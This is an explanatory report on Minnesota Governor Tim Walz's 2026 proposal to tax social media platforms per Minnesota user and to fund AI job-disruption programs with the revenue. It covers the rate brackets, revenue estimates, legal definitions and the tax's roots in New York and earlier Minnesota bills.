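# Tim Walz's 2026 proposal to tax social media platforms and spend the money on AI job disruption

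## What did Walz propose in March 2026?

On 17 March 2026 Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, proposed a monthly tax on large social media platforms. The revenue would have gone into a state account for preparing Minnesota's workers and businesses for artificial intelligence (AI). Platforms would have owed the tax on data they collected after 31 December 2026, and the amount would have depended on how many users a platform had, whatever its income, profit or advertising sales. The Minnesota Department of Revenue estimated in *Governor's Tax Bill* (2026) that 14 platforms would have to pay and that the account would receive about $100 million in a full year. The Legislature left the tax out of the bill it passed in May, as Bloomberg Tax reported in *Property Tax Rebates, Tax Conformity Heads to Minnesota Governor* (2026).

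The proposed tax would apply only to platforms with more than 100,000 users in Minnesota. It is often described more loosely, as in *Governor Walz's 2026 Supplemental Budget* (2026), where the Minnesota Governor's Office described a tax on "tech companies with over 100,000 monthly users". That wording makes it sound like a tax on almost any website with a following. The Minnesota Department of Revenue's *2026 Department of Revenue Governor's Bill Summary* (2026) gives a rate of zero for platforms with 100,000 or fewer "Minnesota consumers", the bill's term for Minnesota residents who have or use an account on a platform that collects data on them. The department assumes that Minnesota has 1.7% of the country's social media users, in line with its share of the population. On that assumption, a platform with a typical share of its users in Minnesota would need almost 6 million US users before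 it owed anything. One with 100,000 users nationwide would have about 1,700 in Minnesota.

Officials were less precise about what the money was for. The *2026 Governor's Supplemental Budget Recommendations* (2026), from the state's budget office, Minnesota Management and Budget, describes two aims. Its entry for the tax describes programs for "workers who experience job loss due to artificial intelligence", while an entry under the state's employment department describes programs to prepare the economy and workforce for "increased artificial intelligence utilization". A laid-off bookkeeper who wants to retrain fits either description, but a firm that wants help installing AI software fits only the second, and its project might eliminate a bookkeeper's job. The bill left the choice between these aims to a new 11-member council.

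### An optional budget and a tied House

Walz proposed the social media tax in his supplemental budget, a list of proposed changes to Minnesota's two-year budget already in force. Legislators passed that two-year budget in June 2025 for fiscal years (FY) 2026-27, which run from July 2025 to June 2027. Minnesota's fiscal year starts on 1 July and is named for the year in which it ends. The Department of Revenue drafted the social media tax and Walz's other tax proposals as the governor's tax bill (SF 5052 in the Senate, HF 5055 in the House).

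The 2025 budget would keep the state government open even if legislators agreed on no changes, according to the League of Minnesota Cities in *Gov. Walz Releases Supplemental Budget Proposal* (2026). This weakened Walz's bargaining position, since opponents of the tax could wait for the session to end in May without risking a shutdown.

It was also Walz's last budget, as he had announced in January 2026 that he would not seek a third term. He was due to leave office in early 2027, just as the tax would have started, so another governor would have run the program almost from the beginning. The bill gave the council until the end of January 2027 to hold its first meeting.

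The House had 67 Republicans and 67 members of the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party (DFL), Walz's party and Minnesota's affiliate of the Democratic Party. The DFL held the Senate by one seat. A bill needs 68 votes to pass the House, so Walz needed at least one Republican there even if every DFL member supported him. Republicans in both chambers had said they would not consider any tax increase that year, and the League gave his tax proposals "long odds". Walz was more hopeful, at least in public. He said at the launch, at a YMCA in St. Paul, that the budget deserved support "across the political spectrum", according to the Miami Herald's *Minnesota Gov. Tim Walz pitches child care tax credit* (2026). In the same story, Mark Johnson, the Senate Republican leader, called the plan "pretty tone deaf", though he was specifically criticizing business loans that he expected to go mostly to Minneapolis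 and St. Paul.

### A large surplus that was mostly spoken for

The state's projected surplus gave Republicans an argument against new taxes. On 27 February the budget office had forecast a surplus of $3.7 billion at the end of FY 2026-27, up $1.3 billion from its November estimate. Lisa Demuth, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that day that tax increases on families and more government spending "should be off the table", as the Minnesota House's news service reported in *Stable budget outlook projects $3.7 billion surplus now* (2026).

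Minnesota would need most of the surplus to cover a projected shortfall in the next two-year budget cycle. The slides for Minnesota Management and Budget's *February 26 Budget and Economic Forecast* (2026) show projected revenue of $70.0 billion and spending of $73.4 billion for FY 2028-29, a shortfall of about $3.36 billion. If legislators left the whole surplus untouched, it would cover the shortfall with $377 million left over. Any of the surplus they spent in 2026 would reduce that $377 million.

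Even this was uncertain. The federal government had just announced that it was halting $259 million in Medicaid money for Minnesota, and Zack Stephenson, the DFL leader in the House, argued that losing it would more than wipe out the improvement since November. The forecasters also listed AI among the risks, saying it might bring either investment and higher productivity or "job loss and bubble".

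Walz's plan changed the totals only modestly. The figures in the table come from the forecast and from Minnesota Management and Budget's *Governor's 2026-27 Supplemental Budget Recommendation* (2026).

| General fund balance | February forecast | With Walz's changes |
|---|---|---|
| End of FY 2026-27 | $3,734 million | $3,671 million |
| End of FY 2028-29, with no allowance for inflation | $1,416 million | $1,788 million |
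| End of FY 2028-29, with an allowance for inflation | $377 million | $730 million |

The inflation allowance is an estimate of the cost of keeping certain services at their present level as prices rise. Programs do not receive that money automatically, so either number is defensible, but the two are easy to confuse. The Walz administration advertised a $1.8 billion balance for FY 2028-29, which is fairly compared with $1.4 billion, not with the $377 million in most news reports of the forecast.

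### The rest of the package

The social media tax was one of many proposals, most of which had nothing to do with AI. Walz wanted to cut the state sales tax rate from 6.5% to 6.425%, which his office called the first such cut in Minnesota's history. He also wanted to extend the tax to legal, accounting, banking and brokerage services that individuals buy, while leaving sales between businesses exempt. Together, the two sales tax changes would have raised a net $79 million in FY 2027 and $243 million over the next two years.

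In *Governor Walz and Lt. Governor Flanagan's 2026 Supplemental Tax Budget*, Paul Marquart (2026), the state's revenue commissioner, estimated that the lower rate would save the average household $32 a year and the tax on newly covered services would cost it $76. But $44 of the $76 came from legal services, which fewer than one household in ten buys. For other households, the two changes would have roughly canceled out.

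The largest tax cut was an expansion of the child and dependent care credit. It would have raised the maximum credit for one child under five from $1,050 to $3,000 and the number of eligible families from 44,300 to 104,800. The expansion would have cost $147 million in FY 2027 and about $299 million in the following budget cycle. Walz also proposed banning assault weapons and taxing handgun sales at 10% and other guns and ammunition at 11%. About $100 million would have gone to housing, including emergency rent assistance in response to Operation Metro Surge, the federal immigration enforcement campaign in Minnesota the previous winter.

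Walz paired these with cuts, most of which would have come after he left office. The items the budget office listed under "Reductions" total about $366 million in FY 2028-29, including $92 million from services for people with disabilities, $57 million from nursing home payments and $50 million from special education. Stricter rules on billing for disability, elder and behavioral health care, which Walz presented as fraud prevention, would have saved another $282 million. But the state also had to provide $194 million for food assistance, mainly because a 2025 federal law had moved part of the cost to the states. Overall, FY 2028-29 spending would have been $189 million lower than forecast and revenue $246 million higher, according to *Governor's FY 2026-27 Supplemental Budget*, a letter from the budget commissioner, Erin Campbell (2026), to legislative leaders.

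### Why the tax does not appear in those totals

None of that $246 million came from the social media tax. Most state taxes go into the general fund, the state's main account, which legislators divide among schools, health care and other programs in each budget. Walz's bill would have made the social media tax dedicated revenue, which the law reserves for a stated purpose, by sending it to an AI readiness account in the state's special revenue fund. Money left at the end of a fiscal year would have stayed in the account, and the council could have allocated it without a new vote.

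Walz's proposal would spend as much on an AI program at the employment department as the social media tax raises after collection costs, leaving the general fund unchanged. Minnesota Management and Budget's *Governor's 2026-27 Supplemental Budget Recommendations, Non-General Funds* (2026) puts both amounts at $46.55 million for FY 2026-27 and $194.2 million for FY 2028-29. Revenue from the firearms tax was directed to the general fund instead, as was revenue from an earlier version of the social media tax. The Minnesota House (2025) reported an estimate that this earlier version, a 2025 bill, would add $92.7 million to the general fund in FY 2027.

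The tax looked smaller in the budget than it was because its revenue was dedicated and so left out of the general fund totals. In *A first look at Governor Walz's 2026 tax proposal* (2026), the Minnesota Budget Project calculated that the tax package would lower general fund revenue by $65 million in FY 2026-27 and raise it by $238 million in FY 2028-29, a net gain of $173 million. It counted another $241 million in dedicated money over the same period. The social media tax would therefore have raised more than Walz's other tax changes combined would have added to the general fund.

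A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that a program meant to last needs ongoing funding, and the surplus was a one-time sum. Paying for the program out of the general fund would have used up nearly two-thirds of the $377 million that the forecast left for FY 2028-29.

The arrangement also had weaknesses. The account's income would have depended on how many Minnesotans used social media, which has no particular connection to how many lose work to AI. It would not have risen to meet a sudden wave of layoffs, and it would have continued even if none came. A later Legislature could also have moved the money elsewhere by passing an ordinary bill, because the bill gave it to the AI program "unless otherwise appropriated in law".

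### Walz's reasons

The Minnesota Governor's Office justified the tax in one sentence, arguing that the state should take steps to prepare because "tech companies see record profits while workers bear the costs". It repeated the sentence four days later in the *Governor Walz Weekly Briefing* (2026), and added in the headline that the budget would "make Big Tech pay their fair share". At the launch, Walz said that unless the state looked after its children and prepared for "this AI transition, our economy won't work".

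Some of this can be checked, using company accounts for the claim of record profits and employment and wage data for the claim that workers are bearing costs from AI. The word "while" also suggests that the profits came at the workers' expense, which would need separate evidence. Neither the announcement nor the briefing gave a figure for any of these claims. Both also moved from "tech companies" in general to social media platforms without explaining why. A company that sells AI systems to employers but runs no social media platform would not have owed the tax.

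Data alone can't settle the "fair share" claim, which also depends on a standard for what a company owes. Someone could accept that profits are at a record and that AI is costing people their jobs, and still think that all taxpayers should pay for retraining. It's also possible to think social media companies pay too little tax while doubting that AI has cost many jobs.

Marquart's argument to legislators was closer to that last position and barely depended on AI. He argued that people's data has value, that platforms collect it "at no cost" and profit from it, and that Minnesota does not tax this exchange as it taxes a sale in a shop, so the tax would give some of that value back.

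This is right as a description of Minnesota's sales tax, but two parts of it are weaker. His own slides noted that users get "free services" in return for their data, so the data is free only if providing those services doesn't count as payment. And a company that pays no tax on data may still pay tax on the profit it makes from data, since Minnesota has a 9.8% corporate tax. His claim about giving value back was about fairness, and the bill matches it only loosely. The platforms would have paid according to how many Minnesotans they collected data on, but the money would have gone to workforce and business programs, whether or not the people in those programs had ever had a social media account.

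## How would the tax be calculated, and how much would it raise?

A platform's tax each month would depend on how many Minnesotans it collected data on that month. It would pay nothing for the first 100,000 people, 10 cents each for the next 400,000, 25 cents each for the next 500,000, and 50 cents each for the rest. A platform that collected data on 3 million Minnesotans would owe $1,165,000 a month, or about $14 million a year.

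The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on harder decisions about which services are social media platforms and which accounts belong to Minnesotans. Article 3, section 5 of the governor's tax bill, the Minnesota House of Representatives' *H.F. No. 5055* (2026), sets the rules for both.

### Which companies would owe the tax

The tax would apply to a "social media platform business", which the bill defines as a for-profit entity that owns, controls or operates a social media platform and collects consumer data in support of its business. Nonprofit social networks would not owe the tax.

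Only people with accounts, free or paid, count as consumers, so someone who watches videos or reads threads without signing in does not. Consumer data means any information that identifies a consumer, relates to them or could reasonably be linked with them, including information the business gets from elsewhere. An email address or a viewing history would be enough, and a commercial platform with accounts almost certainly holds at least one of these. In practice the tax is therefore on accounts, although the bill calls it a tax on data collection, and a platform that halved the amount of data it held on each user would owe the same amount.

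The bill also counts maintaining, using, processing and sharing data as collecting it. On a literal reading, a platform would owe tax every month on someone in Duluth who opened an account in 2019 and hasn't logged in since, because it still maintains that person's data. The platform could reply that the tax covers people "from whom" it collects data "within a month", which suggests that they have to do something in that month. An existing Minnesota law, *325M.32 Scope; Exclusions*, avoids this problem by applying to platforms with more than 10,000 "monthly active account holders" in the state. The tax bill doesn't include the word "active", and older platforms have many abandoned accounts.

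The bill takes its definition of "social media platform" from the same chapter of state law. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *325M.31 Definitions*, a platform is a website, app or other electronic medium that lets account holders create, share and view user-generated content. Social interaction, sharing that content or personal networking must be a substantial purpose of the platform. The definition has 13 exclusions, including search engines, email, internet providers and cloud storage. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok plainly meet the definition, but it is less clear whether some other services do.

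YouTube is almost certainly a platform, since its users upload videos for other people to watch. Its best counterargument relies on an exclusion for streaming services, online games, e-commerce and other websites "where the content is not user generated". YouTube could argue that the quoted phrase limits only the "other" websites, so every streaming service is exempt. But the exclusion also describes comments and chat that are incidental to a site's own content, which fits Netflix much better than YouTube.

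Reddit and LinkedIn fit the definition more clearly. Reddit consists of users' posts and comments, and nothing in the definition requires real names. LinkedIn is for "personal networking", which the definition mentions. The exclusion for portfolio sites where creative professionals find clients applies only to sites designed primarily for those professionals rather than the general public.

WhatsApp is the hardest of the well-known services to classify. People use it mostly for private messages, which most people wouldn't call social media. But they also create and share text, photos and recordings for social interaction, and the exclusions for email, phone companies and workplace communication tools don't cover a messaging app for friends and family. Going by the text alone, the tax would probably apply to WhatsApp. A messaging app with 100 million US users, 1.7% of them in Minnesota, would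 owe about $6.2 million a year.

The definition probably doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot app. The model writes the answers, so they are not content "created by an account holder", and most people use a chatbot to get help, not to share things with other users. The definition could cover an app where people post AI-generated videos to a common feed, or a companion app built around characters that users publish for one another.

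Courts may have to interpret this definition whether or not the tax passes, because NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, has sued over a separate Minnesota warning-label law that uses the same wording (NetChoice, 2026).

### The monthly rates

The rates match those in a 2025 bill and work like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the users within its band.

| Minnesota consumers in the month | Tax for the month |
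|---|---|
| 100,000 or fewer | Nothing |
| 100,001 to 500,000 | $0.10 for each one over 100,000 |
| 500,001 to 1,000,000 | $40,000 plus $0.25 for each one over 500,000 |
| More than 1,000,000 | $165,000 plus $0.50 for each one over 1,000,000 |

The fixed amounts of $40,000 and $165,000 are the tax on the lower bands. A platform with 500,000 consumers would owe 10 cents on 400,000 of them, or $40,000. At 1 million consumers, it would owe that $40,000 plus 25 cents on each of the other 500,000, or $165,000 in total. One more consumer would add 50 cents. Because the tax doesn't jump at the thresholds, a platform would gain almost nothing by keeping its consumer count just below one.

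Three examples show how the bill grows with size:

| Minnesota consumers | Calculation | Monthly tax | Annual tax | Average per consumer per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 200,000 × $0.10 | $20,000 | $240,000 | $0.80 |
| 800,000 | $40,000 + 300,000 × $0.25 | $115,000 | $1.38 million | $1.73 |
| 3,000,000 | $165,000 + 2,000,000 × $0.50 | $1,165,000 | $13.98 million | $4.66 |

The top rate is 50 cents per consumer per month, or $6 a year. Every platform would pay less than that per consumer on average, because the tax on its first million consumers is lower. A platform with 5 million Minnesota consumers, most of the state's population, would pay an average of $5.20 per consumer a year.

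For a platform with more than 1 million consumers, the monthly tax is 50 cents per consumer minus $335,000. The $335,000 is the amount the platform saves each month from the lower rates on its first 1 million consumers, and it matters a good deal for companies that own several platforms.

The bill does not adjust the rates for inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year, 50 cents in a decade would be worth about 37 cents in today's money. The tax also doesn't depend on a platform's earnings, so two platforms with 2 million Minnesota users each would owe $665,000 a month apiece, even if one made ten times as much from each user.

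Platforms would file a return and pay by the 20th of the following month. Once a platform owed any tax, it would have to keep filing until it had owed none for 12 months in a row.

### Counting Minnesotans

The bill counts Minnesota residents, using the state income tax definition. Broadly, a resident is someone whose permanent home is in Minnesota, or who keeps a home there and spends more than half the year in the state. Platforms don't know this about most of their users, so the bill lets the state make two presumptions, which stand unless the platform disproves them.

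The bill presumes that each account is a separate person. It says that a platform should count each consumer only once, but if someone has three Reddit accounts, Reddit would owe tax on all three unless it could show that they belonged to the same person. Facebook asks people to use their real names, so it could find duplicates more easily than a platform built around pseudonyms. A bot is not an individual and so not a consumer, but its account would also count as one until the platform proved otherwise.

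The bill also presumes that a consumer is a Minnesotan if the business has, or can get, information showing a Minnesota home or mailing address or an IP address connected with a Minnesota location. (An IP address is a number that identifies a device's internet connection and roughly indicates where the device is.) A Wisconsin resident who scrolls through TikTok on a lunch break in Minneapolis would count, and so might a traveler who opens the app while changing planes there. The bill sets no minimum number of connections or days.

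Minnesota law already lets platforms use IP addresses, phone location data and addresses that users supply to work out who is in the state. But that law covers where an account holder is located, and the tax depends on where they live. Platforms can often estimate a user's location from technical data alone, but they could need to ask for much more information to prove where each user lives.

Although this is a tax on data collection, its counting rules give platforms a reason to collect more personal data. On a large platform, 200,000 accounts wrongly counted as Minnesotans would cost $1.2 million a year. To remove them from the count, the platform would have to gather better evidence of who its users are and where they live, and collecting that evidence would not raise its tax.

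A platform can avoid most of these problems by agreeing with the revenue commissioner on a method for determining its number of Minnesota consumers. They could, for instance, check a sample of accounts for duplicates and out-of-state users, then adjust the total. For the big platforms this seems much more practical than arguing over individual accounts, and most of them would probably want such an agreement. But the bill sets no criteria for these agreements, so two similar platforms could use different methods and owe different amounts.

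### The credit for another state's tax

If other states passed similar taxes, two states might count the same person. For example, someone with homes in Minnesota and Arizona could have a mailing address in one state and an IP address in the other. The bill offers platforms a credit when another state imposes an excise tax "identical to the tax imposed under this section" on the same consumer.

Read strictly, "identical" would exclude a tax with a different threshold, a different definition of a platform or a top rate of 49 cents. It might also exclude the fee Illinois has since enacted, which has nearly the same rates.

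The bill is also vague about the size of the credit. Minnesota's tax depends on a platform's total number of consumers, so no obvious share of it belongs to any one of them. For a platform with 3 million consumers, the credit could be 50 cents a month, which is how much the tax would fall if one person were removed from the count, or about 39 cents, which is the average tax per person.

The same bill's proposed firearms tax has a better-drafted credit. It covers tax a retailer has "legally due and paid" to another state on the same sales, up to the smaller of the two states' taxes. The social media credit has no such limit and does not require the platform to have paid the other state anything. If two states both adopted Minnesota's wording, a platform could in theory claim a credit in each for the same person and pay neither state. The wording leaves room for that argument, though I doubt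 a tax department would accept it.

### Why it matters whether one company's platforms count separately

Meta owns both Facebook and Instagram, and many people use both. As introduced, the bill treated companies under common ownership as a single entity when deciding what was a social media platform business, and it required each consumer to be counted only once. That suggests Meta would have one tax calculation, with a person who uses both platforms counted once.

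Amendment A26-0172 instead clarified that the tax applies to each platform separately, according to the Minnesota Department of Revenue's *Analysis of H.F. 5055 (Gomez; Davids)* (2026).

Suppose a company owns platform A, with 3 million Minnesota consumers, and platform B, with 2 million. If 1.5 million people use both, the company has 3.5 million different consumers.

| Method | Consumers counted | Monthly tax |
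|---|---|---|
| Platform A alone | 3.0 million | $1,165,000 |
| Platform B alone | 2.0 million | $665,000 |
| Separate calculations, added together | 5.0 million | $1,830,000 |
| One calculation for the company | 3.5 million | $1,415,000 |

Calculating the tax separately for each platform costs this company an extra $415,000 a month, or about $5 million a year. Counting 1.5 million people twice adds $750,000 a month, but the second platform also gets its own set of lower-rate bands, which saves $335,000.

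The amendment would not raise every company's tax. If a company owns two platforms with more than 1 million consumers each, calculating the tax separately for each platform would raise its bill only if more than 670,000 people use both. With less overlap, its bill would fall. Owners of small platforms would also benefit. Two platforms with 90,000 users each and no overlap would owe $8,000 a month if taxed together, but nothing if taxed separately. Facebook and Instagram very likely share enough users that the amendment would increase Meta's bill.

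The amendment did not change the revenue estimate. The Minnesota Department of Revenue's *Analysis of S.F. 5052 (Rest)* (2026), dated 13 April, before the amendment, included the same 14 platforms and the same totals. The department seems to have already been counting platforms separately, in which case the amendment brought the bill into line with the estimate.

### How the state arrived at about $100 million a year

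The department took estimates of each platform's monthly US users from eMarketer, a market research firm, and from the website of Ignite Social Media, a marketing agency. Those estimates came from surveys and web traffic data. The department then counted 1.7% of each platform's US users as Minnesota's share and applied the tax rates.

For a platform with 200 million US users, this gives 3.4 million in Minnesota. The tax would be $1,365,000 a month, or about $16.4 million a year. The department made the same calculation for every platform it expected to exceed 100,000 Minnesota users and added up the results. It did not name the 14 platforms or give their user counts, so nobody outside the department can reproduce the total exactly.

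The estimates are $47.4 million for FY 2027, $96.7 million for FY 2028 and $100.4 million for FY 2029. The first figure is about half the others because the tax would start on 1 January 2027, halfway through the fiscal year, and the department counted six months of collections. Only five monthly payments would fall due by 30 June, since platforms would pay June's tax in July. Counting six months makes sense if the department assigns each payment to the month in which the platform incurred the tax.

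The department assumed that the number of social media users would rise by 2.2% a year and Minnesota's population by 0.4%. Projected revenue grows faster, by 3.8% between FY 2028 and FY 2029. The rate schedule should produce this faster growth, because a large platform pays the full 50 cents for each additional user but less on average for its existing users.

### What would be left after costs

The budget's figures for the tax are slightly lower because they subtract the Department of Revenue's collection costs, which the bill sets at $849,000 in the first year and $1,433,000 in each later year. Minnesota's employment department (DEED) gave legislators the same net figures, $46.550 million and $194.234 million, in its *Governor’s Supplemental Budget Recommendations for DEED* (2026).

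| | FY 2027 | FY 2028 | FY 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | $47.400 million | $96.700 million | $100.400 million |
| Department of Revenue's costs | $0.849 million | $1.433 million | $1.433 million |
| Remainder | $46.551 million | $95.267 million | $98.967 million |

The last two remainders total $194.234 million. Collecting the tax from its 14 payers would cost only about 1.5% of the revenue in a full year.

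DEED's figures still overstate what the programs would receive, because the bill lets DEED keep up to 3% of revenue to staff the AI readiness council and administer its grants. If DEED kept the full 3%, the programs would lose another $5.9 million over FY 2028-29, leaving them about $188 million.

As first drafted, the House bill would have sent all the tax receipts to the general fund, although its title referred to dedicating them. A Minnesota House amendment, A26-0150, would change the destination to the AI readiness account. The amendment appears to correct a drafting error, since the bill already created the account and used it to pay the Department of Revenue's costs.

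### How many accounts the estimate implies

The department didn't publish its user counts, but we can estimate them from the revenue. The tax would raise $96.7 million in FY 2028, or about $8.06 million a month. I assume 14 platforms would still be paying it.

The number of accounts behind that revenue depends on how users are spread across platforms. If all 14 platforms were the same size, each would need about 1.8 million Minnesota consumers, for a total of 25.5 million. That is the highest possible total, because an even spread puts the most consumers in the lower-rate bands. The total is smallest if a few platforms are enormous and the rest have just over 100,000 consumers each. No platform can have more consumers than Minnesota's population of about 5.8 million, so the total can't be much below 20 million.

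A more realistic guess is that seven small platforms have 400,000 Minnesota consumers each and seven large ones share the rest. The large platforms would then average 2.9 million each. The total would be about 23 million accounts, or four for every resident of the state, including children, which is plausible if a typical adult uses five or six platforms a month.

The Senate's version of the tax provides a rough check. The Minnesota Senate's *2026 Senate Taxes Omnibus* (2026), a budget spreadsheet from 28 April, lists a social media tax with rates of 50, 70 and 90 cents that would raise $212.8 million in FY 2028. Assuming the same platforms and user bands, those rates would raise $203 million under my guess of seven large and seven small platforms, and $217 million if there were 14 equal platforms. So the department was probably working with between 23 and 25.5 million accounts. The tax would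 average about $4 a year per account, whether or not companies passed it on.

### How far off the estimate could be

Errors in the user counts would have a proportionally larger effect on revenue. If the true numbers were 10% lower on every platform, revenue would fall by about 13% to 16%, or roughly $13 million to $15 million a year. As with growth, the effect is larger because most of the users involved would be taxed at the top rate.

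An error of 10% would not be surprising. The department treated monthly users as unique people with accounts, but someone who tells a survey they use YouTube may never sign in, and the bill only counts people who do. Each million users removed from the largest platforms' counts for this reason would cut revenue by $6 million a year. The flat 1.7% share is also a simplification. It's a sensible default when platforms don't publish state figures, but Minnesotans may not use every platform at the national rate.

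Other factors could raise revenue. Because each account is presumed to be a separate person, duplicate accounts would count toward the tax, and dormant accounts would too if "maintains" is read literally. Both groups could be large, although platforms could delete dormant accounts to avoid the tax. The department's published assumptions include nothing about platforms changing their behavior.

The Minnesota Department of Revenue's *Analysis of S.F. 5052 (Rest), 1st Engrossment* (2026), dated 7 May, estimates that the Senate's tax would raise $190.9 million in FY 2028, 10% less than the figure in the spreadsheet from nine days earlier. The two figures are for different drafts, so the drop may reflect a change in the tax rather than in the data.

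I think $100 million a year is a reasonable central guess, and anything from $75 million to $125 million would be unsurprising in the first full year. The first returns would arrive in February 2027, so the AI readiness council would see some actual collections before committing much money. That makes the uncertainty less of a problem than it would be for a program with fixed costs from the first day.

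## Where did the idea of a per-user tax come from?

Walz took the design of the tax from a 2025 bill by two Minnesota Democrats, who had adapted a 2021 bill by Liz Krueger, a New York state senator. Neither bill mentioned AI. Both grew out of an older argument among tax scholars about free online services.

### Paying with data

A sales tax is meant to tax what people consume, but in practice it mostly taxes what they pay money for. Shanske (2024), a law professor at the University of California, Davis, gave California legislators the example of a person who pays sales tax on a book of maps while another looks up the same roads on Google Maps untaxed. On this view, both people are consuming something, and the second provides data instead of money, so a state that wants to tax all consumption alike should tax both.

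Tax law doesn't generally exempt a trade just because no cash changes hands. In *Paying with Data* (2018), a post on the tax blog Surly Subgroup, the law professor Adam Thimmesch discussed a coffee shop that gives students coffee in exchange for their data and time. Rhode Island's sales tax law counts barter as a sale, and the taxable price includes any property or services the buyer gives in exchange. If the students' data and time count as property or services, the shop owes sales tax on the coffee.

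Nobody can say what a month of Instagram costs when users hand over their viewing history instead of money. Cowan, Cutler and Baxter (2021), in *Strategic Surrogates or Sad Sinners*, agreed that these trades deserve the same tax as cash sales but thought it impracticable to identify and value them. A fixed charge per user avoids this problem by setting the amount directly. Minnesota's top rate of 50 cents a month is what a 6.5% sales tax would raise on a subscription costing $7.69 a month. That isn't an absurd price for a large social network, though nothing in the bills suggests that anyone derived the rate this way.

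Business groups reject the comparison. Kim and Shanske (2023), in *State Digital Services Taxes*, defended taxes on platforms' revenue, which comes from advertisers, as a way to reach this untaxed barter. Frieden and Lindholm (2024), in *A State DAT Relabeled a Digital Barter Tax*, replied that a tax on advertising falls on sales between businesses and is not a substitute for a tax on what users consume.

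This objection applies less to a per-user tax, because the tax depends on how many people are trading their data, not on what advertisers spend. But the politicians who propose it promise that users won't pay, even though users should bear the tax, as shoppers do, if it stands in for a sales tax.

### How New York came to count heads

New York legislators began with a 2020 bill that would have imposed a 5% tax on the income of companies that profit from New Yorkers' data. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, warned that the tax could apply even to a local grocer who collects addresses and mails out flyers.

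The idea of taxing per user came a year later, in the New York State Senate's *S. 4959* (2021). Plattner, a former state tax official who advises Senator Krueger, traces it to the first months of the pandemic, when New York faced a huge deficit while the biggest internet companies were thriving. Many New Yorkers also felt that free access to a website was a poor trade for their data. Krueger wanted "a little something in return", she said in the press release *Senator Krueger Introduces Bill To Tax The Collection Of Consumer Data* (2021).

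Plattner compares the tax to a severance tax, which states charge on oil or minerals as companies take them out of the ground. But only one company can burn a given barrel of oil, while any number can hold the same data about a person, who still has it too. Plattner concedes part of this and would tax each company anyway. A common reason for taxing oil is that the state is losing something it can't replace, but Plattner himself calls the supply of data inexhaustible.

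The case for basing the tax on the number of users is more practical. Plattner thinks putting a dollar value on each user's data would be artificial, and taxing the volume of data would be arbitrary because much of what companies store turns out to be worth little. Companies already track their monthly users, and they have a reason to report high numbers because advertisers pay for reach.

Reuven Avi-Yonah, Christine Kim (Shanske's coauthor) and Karen Sam also wanted to tax data, but they preferred to tax it by volume and called a head count "neither fair nor efficient". Plattner answered that if a better indicator of value existed, the industry would already be using it. This seems too strong, because advertisers also pay for attention, and someone who scrolls for two hours a day sees far more ads than someone who checks in once a month. Volume might track attention a little better, but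 a head count is much easier to audit.

Minnesota's bills reuse a good deal of New York's text. Krueger's bill has nearly the same wording for the presumption about IP addresses, the rule against counting anyone twice, and the awkward credit for an "identical" tax in another state. Minnesota's tax brackets are quite different, though, and much steeper.

| | New York, 2021 | Minnesota, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
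| Tax starts above | 1 million consumers (about 5% of the population) | 100,000 consumers (about 1.7%) |
| Lowest monthly rate | 5 cents | 10 cents |
| Top monthly rate | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| Top rate starts above | 10 million consumers (about half the population) | 1 million consumers (about a sixth) |
| Monthly tax on 3 million consumers | $150,000 | $1,165,000 |
| Average yearly tax per consumer, for a company that reaches half the population | $2.70 | $4.61 |

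Plattner's main argument for graduated rates was that doubling a very large data set may more than double its value, but he knew of no study of this. He also said that policymakers were comfortable charging big companies more.

Krueger's bill would have taxed any business that collected data on enough New Yorkers, including retailers and credit card companies. It was written this broadly partly to avoid breaking the federal law against discriminatory internet taxes. Minnesota's sponsors limited the tax to social media companies, which made it easier to explain but left most of the bartering untaxed, probably including that of the Google Maps user in Shanske's example.

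New York legislators reintroduced the bill in each of the next two sessions, according to the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A6199* (2021). In fall 2025, Chicago enacted a tax that was "very much modeled" on the bill, according to one participant in *Checking In on Data Taxes and Related Reforms*, a discussion by Enrich, Mazerov and colleagues (2026).

### The Minnesota drafts

Ann Rest, the DFL senator who chaired the Senate Taxes Committee, introduced a first version of the tax, *SF3065*, in the Minnesota Senate on 27 March 2025. The bill set one rate for each size of platform and, on its natural reading, applied that rate to all of a platform's users. The tax would therefore have jumped at each threshold. A platform with exactly 1 million Minnesota consumers would have owed $250,000 a month, and gaining one more would have doubled the tax to $500,000.

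About a week later, Rest had a second version, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 3197* (2025), with the banded rates that Walz's bill later reused. The banded rates removed the jumps and cut the tax by about $4 million a year for every platform with more than 1 million consumers.

The second version had a worse drafting problem. It defined a "social media platform business" as a for-profit entity that collected data on more than 100,000 Minnesota consumers, without requiring that the business run a social media platform. Under a literal reading, a bank with a popular app might have owed the tax.

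Aisha Gomez, a DFL representative from Minneapolis who co-chaired the House Taxes Committee, introduced the House version, HF 3117, on 7 April. The Minnesota Department of Revenue's *Social Media Gross Receipts Tax* (2025), published the next day, estimated that the tax would raise $45.5 million in FY 2026, when it would run for half the year, and $92.7 million in FY 2027. The four-year total was about $334 million, from 14 platforms. The department used essentially the same method for Walz's version, which is why the two estimates are so close.

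### The hearings of 9 April 2025

Both tax committees heard the bill on the same morning. The sponsors' most immediate reason for it was the budget. Derosier (2025) reported in *Minnesota to Consider Tax on Social Media Platforms* that the state expected a $456 million surplus for the coming two years and then a $6 billion deficit. Rest promised that "every penny raised will help us balance our state's budget" and that no Minnesotan would be taxed, according to the Minnesota Senate DFL's *Senator Ann Rest Says Taxes Committee Hears “First-In-the-Nation” Measure*.

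We Make Minnesota, a coalition of labor and community groups, supported the bill. Its director, Bernstein (2025), wrote to the committee that data collection was profitable, growing and untaxed by the state, so taxing it would relieve the pressure to raise other taxes. Without new revenue, the coalition expected cuts that would hurt families, workers and seniors, but Bernstein said the bill would not be enough by itself to avoid them. ISAIAH, a progressive faith group, and a union of state professional employees also spoke in favor.

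The Council On State Taxation (COST), whose members are about 500 large companies, opposed it. Wethekam and Nicely (2025), in *COST Opposes New Excise Tax on Social Media Businesses*, called it a tax on business inputs, the things companies buy to make or sell something else. They were concerned about "pyramiding". If a tax makes a shop's advertising more expensive and the shop raises its prices, its customers then pay sales tax on the higher price, and nobody sees the combined rate. This objection is reasonable if advertisers are the platforms' real customers, but if users are the customers, as in the barter argument, the tax falls on consumption, which is where COST would want it.

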